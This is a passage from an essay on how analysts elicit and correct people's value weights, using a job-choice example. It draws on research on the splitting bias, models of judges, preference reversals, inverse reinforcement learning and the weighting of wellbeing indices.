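*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a mathematical correction for splitting. The correction assumes that people start with equal weights on all the items and then adjust too little towards their real preferences. Suppose Ruth's real weights are 0.5 on income, 0.3 on family time and 0.2 on useful work, and she adjusts only halfway.

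| | Income | Family time | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Stated, with three items | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Stated, with family time split in two | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Splitting family time makes it look more important than income, but the size of the change also shows how far Ruth adjusts from equal shares. The split raised family time's equal starting share from 1/3 to 1/2, an increase of 0.167, and her stated weight rose by half that amount. An analyst who asked both ways could therefore infer that she adjusts halfway, and work back to weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

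The accuracy of the correction depends on its assumption about where people start. If the analyst overestimated the bias, the correction would distort the answers of someone whose values really were almost equal in weight. The assumption has some independent support from a test by Rezaei, which Sun and colleagues describe. The test had known right answers, and both SMART and swing weighting gave too little weight to the more important attributes and too much to the less important ones.

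An analyst working with a client can simply point out a contradiction and ask again. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method and asking more questions than the arithmetic requires, to reveal contradictions. Their own participants got no feedback on contradictions and couldn't change their answers, and Sun and colleagues also left out the revisions that are a normal part of their procedure. Both experiments may therefore make elicitation look less reliable than it is when done well, though there is little direct evidence about this. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting* (2000), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen were surprised to find no reports of these biases in real applications. They thought practitioners had ignored the risk rather than avoided it.

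### Does the exercise help people choose?

Even an inaccurate method might help people make better decisions, and medical researchers have tested this in randomised trials. Patients often have to choose between treatments that differ in side effects, convenience and chances of success. Many decision aids therefore include an exercise, called *values clarification*, to help patients work out what matters to them.

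*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 33 articles on trials of 43 such exercises, including ranking, rating scales, lists of pros and cons, and choice experiments. Compared with no exercise, or with encouraging people to think about their values, the exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). They also reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain and unsupported people feel about a choice, by a fifth of a standard deviation.

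Both effects are small but fairly well established, although some of the combined results varied a lot from trial to trial. If the first figure applied to everyone, about one more person in 25 would make a choice that fitted their values.

Exercises that used multicriteria decision analysis, the method closest to the weighted sum, led to more choices that agreed with people's values than the other kinds did. In these exercises, people say how much each attribute matters to them, and a model calculates how well each treatment fits those weights. The arithmetic might help people act on what they care about, or people might follow a recommendation because a computer gives them one. Agreement between choices and stated values doesn't show which explanation is right, because a patient who states the wrong weights and follows the resulting recommendation still counts as having chosen in line with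 her values.

A later trial avoids part of this problem. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, recruited 282 people with current or past cancer other than lung cancer and asked them to imagine choosing between surgery and a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy for early lung cancer. One group did no exercise before choosing, one ranked six attributes of the treatments, and one rated 12 pairs of imaginary treatments in a conjoint task. The third group then saw which attributes mattered most to them, but not which treatment fitted best.

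Overall, neither exercise reduced decisional conflict or made people feel clearer about their values. The ranking task made participants aged 65 and over feel clearer and younger ones less clear. But people who did the conjoint task made more choices that agreed with their values than those who did no exercise.

This last result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers added the measure after collecting the data, and used it to predict each person's choice from a single attribute, usually the one that mattered most. They identified that attribute from the conjoint group's preferences between whole imaginary treatments, but from a ranking that the group with no exercise made after choosing. Such preferences may predict a choice between two more treatments better than a ranking does, even if the task didn't help anyone decide.

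### Is everything that remains psychology?

The commenter is right about the arithmetic. Once Ruth gives consistent answers about swings or trade-offs, a few lines of algebra produce her weights. The errors come from how people use numbers, where they start, and what they take "important" to mean.

Mathematics can't always repair inconsistent answers, though. Suppose Ruth says that the salary swing matters twice as much as the commuting swing and three times as much as the usefulness swing, and that the commuting swing matters twice as much as the usefulness swing. Her two answers of "twice" imply that the salary swing should matter four times as much as the usefulness swing, not three. A minute is worth £300 if the analyst uses her direct comparison of salary and commuting, but £400 if the analyst uses her comparisons of each with usefulness. No theorem can identify which answer was the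 mistake. The compromise rule that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen used gives about £330 and the one that Sun and colleagues used gives about £335, which supports the commenter, since the choice between rules matters much less here than Ruth's answers.

But psychology and mathematics are less separate than the commenter suggested. The question "How important is salary to you?" makes sense in ordinary conversation, but it fails mathematically here because it doesn't give the range of salaries being compared. The methods that best account for the range are the ones whose questions come closest to what a weight means. So part of the remaining work is to design questions that people can answer and whose answers the formula can use.

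The claim also assumes that Ruth has a rate of exchange before anyone asks her. If the question partly creates the answer, better questions would make her weights steadier but no more accurate.

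## Do inconsistent choices conceal a consistent set of weights?

The LessWrong commenter believed that Ruth has a rate of exchange before anyone asks, but applies it badly because the computation is hard. The commenter drew an analogy with expert judgement. Researchers can fit a weighted sum to an expert's past judgements and use it to judge new cases. This formula often does better than the expert, apparently because it keeps the expert's knowledge without the errors caused by tiredness and off days. If a simple formula based on a doctor's judgements can diagnose a disease better than the doctor, the commenter reasoned, one based on Ruth's might satisfy her values better than the decisions she makes in real time.

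### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on psychiatric diagnosis. He used data on 861 patients with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had filled in a personality questionnaire that produced 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only these scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses in this step, so the weights reflected only the psychologist's judgments.

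The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical formula reached 0.31, and 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were based on. The formulas were still more accurate when Goldberg built them from a small set of patients and tested them on the rest.

An equation from earlier work on judgement shows why the gain was so small:

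gain = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ how closely the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between those two sums. C measures how closely the psychologist's departures from a weighted sum match those of the diagnoses. For the typical psychologist, the first term was about 0.07, which is the accuracy the formula gained by applying the same weights every time. The second was about 0.05, which is the accuracy it lost because the psychologists had correctly noticed some patterns that a weighted sum can't represent.

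Goldberg also averaged all 29 ratings of each patient. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This supports the idea that the formulas work by removing individual lapses, since averaging had already removed most of them.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a similar study of graduate admissions, which Dawes had published in 1971. The psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 of their students on a five-point scale, from outstanding to dropped out in academic difficulty. The admissions committee's earlier opinions of the students had a correlation of only 0.19 with these ratings, though Dawes could calculate it for just 23 students. A formula fitted to the committee's opinions, using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's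 previous college, had a correlation of 0.25 with the faculty's ratings.

The same pattern appears across a much larger set of studies. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. (The version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks.) People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and formulas fitted to those judgements averaged 0.64. The formulas' advantage was larger when people were inconsistent and smaller when they had more expertise.

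The commenter was right that a formula copied from an expert is often more accurate than the expert, but the size of that advantage is less certain. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy from other statistics, and noted that a real test requires new cases. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) criticised earlier reviews for failing to correct properly for measurement error and other artefacts.

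### Random weights do about as well

In 1971, Dawes explained this result much as the commenter did, by saying that the expert follows valid principles poorly and the formula extracts those principles. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he quoted this explanation and added, "I was wrong."

Dawes had wondered what would happen if the weights didn't come from an expert. A research assistant programmed a computer to choose weights at random, keeping only the right direction, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They tried 10,000 such formulas in each study. He also tried giving every item the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the correct answers in five studies.

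| What people judged | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon faculty's later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
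| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the experts' own weights in all five studies, and random weights beat them in three. The ellipse study is a special case, because the experimenters had calculated the values with a formula that treated size, shape and greyness alike. The other studies were not set up to favour equal weights. So if a formula fitted to Ruth produced good decisions, that would not show that it had recovered her weights, because a formula with almost any positive weights might have done as well.

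Dawes's explanation is that quite different weights often produce similar scores. If x and y are uncorrelated and vary equally, x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. An analyst who mistakenly reversed Ruth's weights would still rank a wide assortment of jobs roughly as she would.

This result depends on x and y not being negatively correlated, but on a real shortlist they often are. If the correlation between x and y is −0.5, the correlation between the two sums is only 0.5. At −0.8 it is zero, so a job's score on one sum doesn't help us predict its score on the other. Ruth's weights therefore matter most for the kind of shortlist she is likely to have, and the studies of prediction provide little evidence about such shortlists.

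### Nothing to check the answer against

Dawes could reject his first explanation because he knew which patients were psychotic and how the students had turned out. If an analyst's formula ranks the hospital above the bank but Ruth joins the bank, there is no comparable fact to show whether the formula or her choice was right.

Goldberg meant his method for situations where the answers are not available. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to judge from a phone call whether the caller will attempt suicide. He argued that if formulas beat people where we can check, we can reasonably expect them to do so where we can't. That is a fair inference about suicide, because the caller either will or won't attempt it, even if the psychologist never finds out. The inference is much less secure for Ruth, because the commenter's critics doubt that there is any fact about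 what her weights are. The research can't settle this, because Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that had no data on the correct answers.

The lack of a check matters for the second term in Goldberg's equation. He needed the diagnoses to tell that some of the psychologists' departures from a weighted sum were insights. Suppose Ruth often picks a balanced job that the formula ranks second. The analyst can call this a lapse and let the formula correct it, but she may value the balance. A formula that can only add treats any interaction between her values as error, so it can't show that her values combine by addition.

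Some real lapses would also end up in the formula. Dawes's 1971 explanation required that the expert's errors not be systematically related to the things being judged. Errors caused by headaches and boredom probably meet that condition. But suppose Ruth's real weight on family time is 0.3, and she forgets family time whenever a job pays more than £70,000. If half the jobs she judges pay that much, and family time doesn't depend on pay, the formula that best fits her judgements will give family time a weight of about 0.15 for every job, including those where she remembered it.

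Dawes describes one case in which a formula settled a dispute about values. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a bullet that was better at stopping people from firing back. Civil liberties groups and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The bullet with the highest score stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

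Listing the criteria and scoring the bullets on them worked here. The new bullet was a Pareto improvement on the old one, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that were not Pareto-inferior to any other, and no test could show whether equal weights led to the right choice.

We could ask Ruth a year later whether she is happy in her job, but her own happiness may be only part of what she wanted. We could also show her the formula's choice beside her own and ask which she endorses. Her answer would be useful evidence, but it would be another judgement by the same person, and it might change if we presented the choices differently.

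### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists think people often have no settled trade-offs for a formula to recover. Their best evidence is the *preference reversal*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered around 1970. In a version they ran at a Las Vegas casino in 1973, gamblers compared two bets:

- Bet A gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
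- Bet B gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets have an expected gain of 9 chips, and about half the gamblers chose each one. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked the gamblers for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen A put a higher price on B. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, which is also in chips, whereas people making a choice focus more on the chance of winning.

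Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar effect on trade-offs in 1988. In their study, one road safety programme would limit deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and another would limit them to 570 at $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose between them took the first, so they were willing to pay at least $614,000 per death prevented. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Hardly any of their answers implied a value that high. The two methods would therefore give an analyst different weights for the same two values.

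Baruch Fischhoff described a range of interpretations in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). At one extreme, people already have an answer to any question about their values, and the researcher only has to ask it clearly. At the other, they have a few basic values and have to work out what these imply for each new question. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences as they answer, and that the form of the question affects the result.

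In *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, Carenini and Poole (2002) work out the consequences for computer programs that learn what their users want. They start from research by the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and others, who found that people switch between ways of deciding. People want an accurate decision, but they also want to save effort, avoid unpleasant feelings and be able to justify their choice.

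Suppose Ruth is tired and rejects jobs one requirement at a time. If she starts with income and rejects anything below 50, only the bank is left. If she starts with family time and rejects anything below 40, she rules out the bank, then picks the hospital because it pays more than the council. Weights fitted to her first decision would suggest that she cares mostly about money, and weights fitted to the second would suggest that she cares more about her family, even though she used no weights in either decision.

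Carenini and Poole therefore think a program can learn from someone's behaviour to predict what they will do in similar circumstances, but to give good advice, it would first have to work out which strategy the person was using. The commenter's formula was supposed to improve on Ruth's decisions, so it faces the harder task. Carenini and Poole also repeat a comparison by Payne and Bettman's group, that eliciting preferences is closer to architecture than to archaeology. If so, an analyst has to build Ruth's preferences rather than find them intact, and can do this well or badly. Making her consider the range of each value and showing her what her answers imply would help the analyst do it well.

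The evidence is strongest for unfamiliar questions. Few people have put a price on a bet or on a road safety programme. Ruth may have turned down overtime for years and know quite well what an evening at home is worth to her, but have no idea how much salary she would give up for more useful work. She would then have descriptive weights for one pair of values but not for the other. Familiarity doesn't guarantee consistency, though. When Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked people about their own likely careers, the best job still depended on the weighting method for nearly a third of them.

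### More weights, for the choices themselves

If Ruth's choices conflict, perhaps an analyst could combine them into the single ranking that represents them best. Chambers and Hayashi (2008) studied what this would involve in *Choice and individual welfare*. They give the example of buying a present for a friend who chooses x when the options are x and y, but chooses y when z is also available. We could buy x because the friend chose it when only x and y were available, or y because the friend chose it from more options.

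Chambers and Hayashi's main condition is that if two sets of choices each support ranking x above y, the combined data should too. They add some technical conditions, and one version of the theorem also requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how often the person chooses those two. Under these conditions, an option's score must be a weighted sum of how often she chooses it in each situation. The weights represent what Chambers and Hayashi call a "prior view" of how much a choice in each situation should count.

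Suppose Ruth takes the bank job when the only alternative is the hospital job, but takes the hospital job when the council job is also available. The bank ranks first if her choice between two jobs gets more weight, and the hospital ranks first if her choice among three does. Wei Dai's question about how to pick the weights therefore applies to these new weights too. We can't use Ruth's choices to pick them, because the weights determine what her choices imply. Chambers and Hayashi accept this, and describe the resulting ranking as a suitable proxy for a person's welfare without claiming that it is her true preference.

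### The rational agent inside

Economists who study human error have had a version of this dispute. Some propose to help people by working out what those people would choose with full attention, information and self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent.

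A cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. He might not choose the same thing both times even if he thought clearly. He could know all about calories and have perfect self-control, and still feel more like eating whatever he sees first. He would then have made no mistake in reasoning, so correcting his mistakes would not give him a consistent preference.

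Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct for mistakes in people's preferences without believing in an inner agent. They need only think that preferences free of certain mistakes are a better guide to what is good for someone. This seems right in many cases. If Ruth accepts the bank's offer because she misread the salary, we can discount that choice without a theory of her inner self.

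However, Hausman's defence isn't enough to support the commenter's claim that people's preferences could be consistently combined. That claim requires the preferences that remain after we remove errors to agree on one set of weights, and removing errors one at a time doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose Ruth prefers the bank after reading about house prices and the hospital after an evening with her children, and has all the facts both times. Neither preference is obviously mistaken.

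### The same choices from different values

A theorem about artificial intelligence makes the problem more general. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer a reward function, which is a numerical description of what the person wants. Stuart Armstrong, whose earlier theorem Nisan had used to defend the weighted sum, proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal this function. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), divides a person into the reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases.

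**Theorem.** For any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour.

The proof takes one line. Let the planner produce the behaviour regardless of the reward function.

For example, Ruth has to choose between the bank and the hospital. Each of the four rows in the table gives a different account of her, but all four predict that she will choose the bank.

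| Her weights on income, family time and useful work | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | She takes the job with the highest total. |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | She treats income as a quarter more important than it is to her and family time as a quarter less, then takes the highest total. |
| 0, 0, 0 | She wants nothing, and acts from habits that happen to match the first row. |
| −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | She takes the job with the lowest total. |

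The accounts also agree about every other choice she could face. In the second row, for example, her bias turns 0.4 and 0.4 into 0.5 and 0.3, so she always acts like the Ruth in the first row. Yet the accounts call for different advice. On the first, the bank is the better job by 57 to 54, while on the second, the hospital is better by 56 to 50 and she needs protection from her weakness for high salaries. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which account is right, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

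The last two rows are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't exclude them by preferring simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any account of Ruth's wants and planner generates her behaviour. Its program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.

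2. The third account needs only a program for her behaviour and a few extra lines to say that she wants nothing. It is therefore almost as short as an account can be.

3. The fourth account is the first with two signs reversed, one in her wants and one in her planner. Reversing them takes very little code, so simplicity can't tell us whether she wants a thing or its opposite.

4. A realistic account has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. It will probably be longer than the absurd ones.

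The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of those people would have to include details like that. The other steps depend on the choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic account was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express their few extra operations briefly.

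The theorem means that the commenter's claim about consistent preferences and faulty computation is one of many accounts that fit the same choices, so the commenter needed a reason beyond the choices themselves to prefer that account. The theorem doesn't imply that Ruth has no values or that nobody can know them.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. An analyst can get a definite answer about Ruth by making such assumptions explicit.

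The most common assumption is that her errors are random. She usually takes the job with the higher total, and she does so more reliably when the difference is larger. In the standard model, the odds that she takes one job rather than another are e^d to 1, where d is the difference between their totals on a suitable scale. If she takes the bank three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and d is about 1.1. Each pair of jobs gives an equation like this, and a few pairs are enough to determine her weights. Analysts usually make an assumption of this kind when they fit statistical models to choice experiments.

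If the second account of Ruth is true, though, this method will give the wrong answer. Her choices imply that an hour at home is worth £1,500, but under her real weights it is worth £2,500. Collecting more choices would make the estimate more precise but no closer to £2,500.

The analyst could instead assume a particular bias. Suppose the analyst thinks Ruth gives high salaries too much weight when she sees them first, and shows her some jobs with the salary at the top and others with the hours at the top. Her choices imply £1,500 an hour in the first format and £2,500 in the second. The experiment shows that the format affects her choices, but it can't show that £2,500 is the undistorted figure, because reading about the hours first might make her sentimental about her family. The analyst still has to assume that one format reveals what she wants, or that the truth lies between them. Asking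 Ruth may help, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Recent work relies on both kinds of assumption. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues inferred language models' values from their choices between pairs of outcomes. They fitted a utility with random variation to each outcome and calculated rates of exchange, such as how many lives in one country count as much as one life in another. Their method assumes that a model's choices vary randomly around fixed utilities. In their 2026 experiment, Sun and colleagues instead assumed that participants had a specific bias, stopping too close to the starting point, and fitted one set of weights to all of a participant's answers. If a participant had no single set of weights, the calculation would still have produced one.

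The assumption of random error is at least testable. The three preferences of Nisan's would-be mermaid run in a circle. Suppose she acts on each of them nine times out of ten. No fixed utilities fit her choices, because each option would need a higher utility than the one before it, all the way around the circle. The model fits best when all three options have the same utility, but it then predicts that she will choose each option in a pair half the time.

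The casino gamblers fail it too. Random slips should have produced reversals in both directions, but 87% of those who chose bet A put the higher price on B, while only about one in ten of those who chose B put the higher price on A. The commenter's explanation fits a person whose answers scatter around a steady rate of exchange. If her answers shift in the same direction every time the question changes, averaging them or fitting a formula to them won't show which question she answered correctly.

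## Could the weights a person has be the wrong ones?

Suppose Ruth now values an hour at home at £1,500 a year however an analyst asks the question, so she prefers the bank. Her sister thinks this is a mistake. She accepts the scores and the arithmetic, and agrees that Ruth would pay £1,500, but she thinks an hour with the children is worth more. Whether the sister could be right depends on what makes a set of weights correct, and there are four main answers.

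| What makes Ruth's weights correct | Could £1,500 an hour be wrong? |
|---|---|
| They match the trade-offs she makes now | Only if the analyst measured them badly |
| They match the trade-offs she would make if she knew more and thought it through | Yes, if that would change her mind |
| They match how much each thing contributes to a good life | Yes, even if nothing would change her mind |
| Any consistent weights will do | No, and neither could £15 or £15,000 |

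People who build wellbeing indices face the same question in public. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for instance, combines health, education and income into one score for each country, so someone has to decide how much each counts.

### From facts about people to weights

*Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) describes eight ways of setting the weights and sorts them into three classes. *Data-driven* weights depend only on how people are faring. One method gives a deprivation more weight the rarer it is, so lacking a refrigerator counts for more once most households own one. *Normative* weights depend only on judgements about what matters, as when researchers weight everything equally or consult experts. *Hybrid* weights use both kinds of information. A researcher might base them on how strongly income and health are associated with people's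 reported satisfaction with life.

The main objection to data-driven weights is that they derive what ought to be from what is. David Hume argued that no statement of fact implies a statement of value, which Decancq and Lugo call Hume's guillotine. One data-driven method gives each person whichever weights produce her best score. If Ruth took the bank job, this method would put most of the weight on income because the bank pays well. But a high income might be what is easiest for her to get rather than what she values most. Normative weights avoid this problem, but they apply somebody's idea of a good life to people who may not share it.

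Asking people for their own trade-offs doesn't seem to escape the guillotine, though Decancq and Lugo think it does. Ruth's willingness to give up £1,500 for an hour at home is a fact about her, just as her salary is. We need a further premise to conclude that an index, or Ruth herself, should use that rate. In an earlier version of the survey, Decancq and Lugo supplied one by adopting the principle that weights should respect people's preferences. The principle is plausible, but it is itself a value judgement.

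Any standard also has to apply to trade-offs, since a weight means little without the rest of the formula. Decancq and Lugo show this with a family of rules that includes the weighted sum. The amount of one thing a person should give up for a little more of another is

(w₁/w₂) × (s₁/s₂) × (v₂/v₁)^(1 − β)

Here v₁ is the score on the thing gained and v₂ the score on the thing given up. Each s is the rate at which a score rises with the amount of the thing it measures, and β determines how easily one thing can make up for another. If β is 1, the rule is a weighted sum and the last factor disappears. If β is 0, the rule multiplies the scores. Suppose Ruth uses the multiplying rule with equal weights. At the bank, where she scores 90 for income and 20 for family time, a point of family time is worth 4.5 points of income. At the hospital, where she scores 40 and 60, it is worth two-thirds of a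 point. Her sister could object to either rate, but not to the equal weights alone.

### What people say they would choose

The case for Ruth's present trade-offs is that she knows her own life best and will live with the result. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, applied this idea to wellbeing indices. They compiled a list of 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics, and used it to pose hypothetical choices to about 4,600 Americans.

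Each respondent made 30 choices between two options with different consequences over the next four years. One option might leave her health somewhat better, for example, while the other gave her much more freedom to choose how to live. A computer randomly picked which two to six aspects differed between the options, and by how much. Respondents said which option they preferred and how strongly. A regression then estimated how much each aspect influenced their choices.

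When people made choices about their own lives, the overall wellbeing of themselves and their families had the largest coefficient, 0.46. Moving it from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other therefore shifted the average preference by 46% of the scale. Being a good, moral person scored 0.40, and having a meaningful life scored 0.32. Not feeling anxious scored only 0.13, although Britain's statistics office had recently made anxiety the subject of one of its four questions about wellbeing. Power over other people, social status and having a higher income than others were close to the bottom, with coefficients near or below zero.

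The results for status are hard to believe as a description of what people want, because much other evidence suggests that people care about status a lot. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have. The researchers don't consider this clearly a fault, since such preferences may be a better guide to a person's welfare. But the survey would then measure something between the trade-offs people make now and those they would make on reflection, and anyone using the weights would have to decide which of the two they wanted.

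The survey also let respondents decide how much extra health "much higher" meant. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used numbers instead. People rated their present level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes from those levels. Someone who prefers 4 more points of one aspect to 5 more of another values a point of the first at more than 1.25 points of the second. The estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people, covering 126 aspects. Among parents, a point of their children's health was worth 67 points of the average aspect, and a point of life satisfaction about two.

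Some of that gap may come from people wanting to look good. Separate ratings of how embarrassing it would be to admit wanting each aspect explained about 15% of the variation in the estimates. In a revised abstract, Benjamin and colleagues give a range, from estimates with no correction for this bias to ones that probably correct for it too much. The study also found far larger differences within demographic groups than between them, which is a good reason not to give Ruth the average weights of women her age.

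People also tended to value another point of an aspect less if they already had a lot of it. The researchers interpret this in terms of supply and demand. If someone has little of a thing, something is probably preventing her from getting it if she badly wants more, while her tastes are probably different if she doesn't. But someone who has given up hope of getting it would look the same as someone who never wanted it.

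The main difficulty with treating a person's present trade-offs as the target is that the weights behind them may be wrong. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people who live with deprivation can come to want only what seems within reach. Ruth might value an hour at home at £1,500 because years of long shifts have taught her not to expect free evenings. Her answer would then be steady, but her sister would still have reason to question it.

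### What Ruth would want if she knew more

The sister might mean that Ruth would agree with her if she really understood what the bank job would be like. The philosopher Peter Railton defended a standard of this kind in 1986. On his view, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

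Under this standard, Ruth can be wrong without anyone else being the judge. Suppose a fully informed Ruth would keep in mind the evenings she was going to miss and would value an hour at £2,500. Then £1,500 is a mistake by her own informed judgment. The standard is what the informed Ruth would want for herself as she actually is, so it doesn't assume that she should live as if she already had the extra knowledge.

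David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the information this standard requires. To compare two lives, Ruth would have to know what each is like to live, and some lives are the way they are because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who has no idea what else society offers. Someone who had already tried city life could not experience Amish life as that person does. Even if Ruth forgot each life before she began the next, then recovered all her memories at the end, she would still have to judge the lives from some final standpoint. It is unclear why that standpoint should have authority over the ones she had while living each life.

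The objection is strong against a complete ranking of every life Ruth could lead. It matters less for a choice between a bank and a hospital, since a few days at each workplace and some frank conversations with the staff would tell her most of what she needs to know. In practice, the problem is knowing when to stop gathering information. She might value an hour at £2,000 after talking to bankers with children, then at £1,700 after going through her pension forecast. Her answers might not settle as she learned more, and then the standard would give her no single figure.

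### What is good for people, whatever they want

Ruth's sister may be making a stronger claim, that time with one's children is a large part of a good life and that Ruth would be wrong to deny it however much she knew. Objective accounts of wellbeing list things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, knowledge and friendship. These accounts deal well with cases where people have resigned themselves to going without something. If a woman who never had the chance to go to school has stopped wanting an education, an index that used her own weights might show no loss, but an index with a fixed weight on schooling would show one.

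Defending such a list is easier than saying how much each item counts. Decancq and Lugo quote the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who found little in philosophy or economics to help trade off the suicide rate against the literacy rate. The usual solution is equal weights, which the Human Development Index used on the grounds that its three dimensions were equally important.

Until 2010, the index added up its three equally weighted scores, with income on a logarithmic scale, so the amount of money that would make up for a lost year of life expectancy was proportional to a country's income. Decancq and Lugo calculate that it was nearly $7,000 in Belgium but only $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. Part of this difference is reasonable, because an extra dollar does less for a Belgian. But anyone who calls the weights objectively correct has to justify both amounts, and saying that the dimensions are equally important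 doesn't do that. The 2005 report that accompanied the index denied that gains in income could compensate for lost life expectancy, though the formula allowed it.

### Any weights, as long as they are consistent

The last standard requires only consistency. It fits the theorems behind the weighted sum, which leave the choice of weights open. It also means that neither Ruth's sister nor a panel of experts can overrule her.

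If no weights can be wrong, almost any ranking becomes acceptable when the options are good in different ways. Decancq and Lugo describe a 1987 study that compared 329 American metropolitan areas on climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights, 134 of them could come first and 150 could come last, including 59 that could do either.

A consistency standard also does little to explain Ruth's own doubts. When she lies awake wondering whether she gives her children too little weight, she isn't checking whether her answers are consistent. And if two of her answers do conflict, the standard doesn't determine which one she should change.

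A more moderate view is that some weights are unreasonable but no single set is correct. Decancq and Lugo discuss using a range of acceptable weights and leaving some options unranked. If Ruth accepted every value from £1,500 to £2,500 an hour, she would have to leave the bank and the hospital unranked, because their order reverses at about £1,790.

### Revising the weights until nothing feels wrong

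Analysts can help a client without first settling which standard is right. Phillips (1984), in *A theory of requisite decision models*, calls a model *requisite* when its form and content are sufficient to solve the problem. The analyst and the people who have the problem build a first version and look at its results. If someone feels uneasy about the results, the group uses that unease to improve the model. They also change the numbers to see how the results respond, which can prompt new intuitions. They stop when no new intuitions arise.

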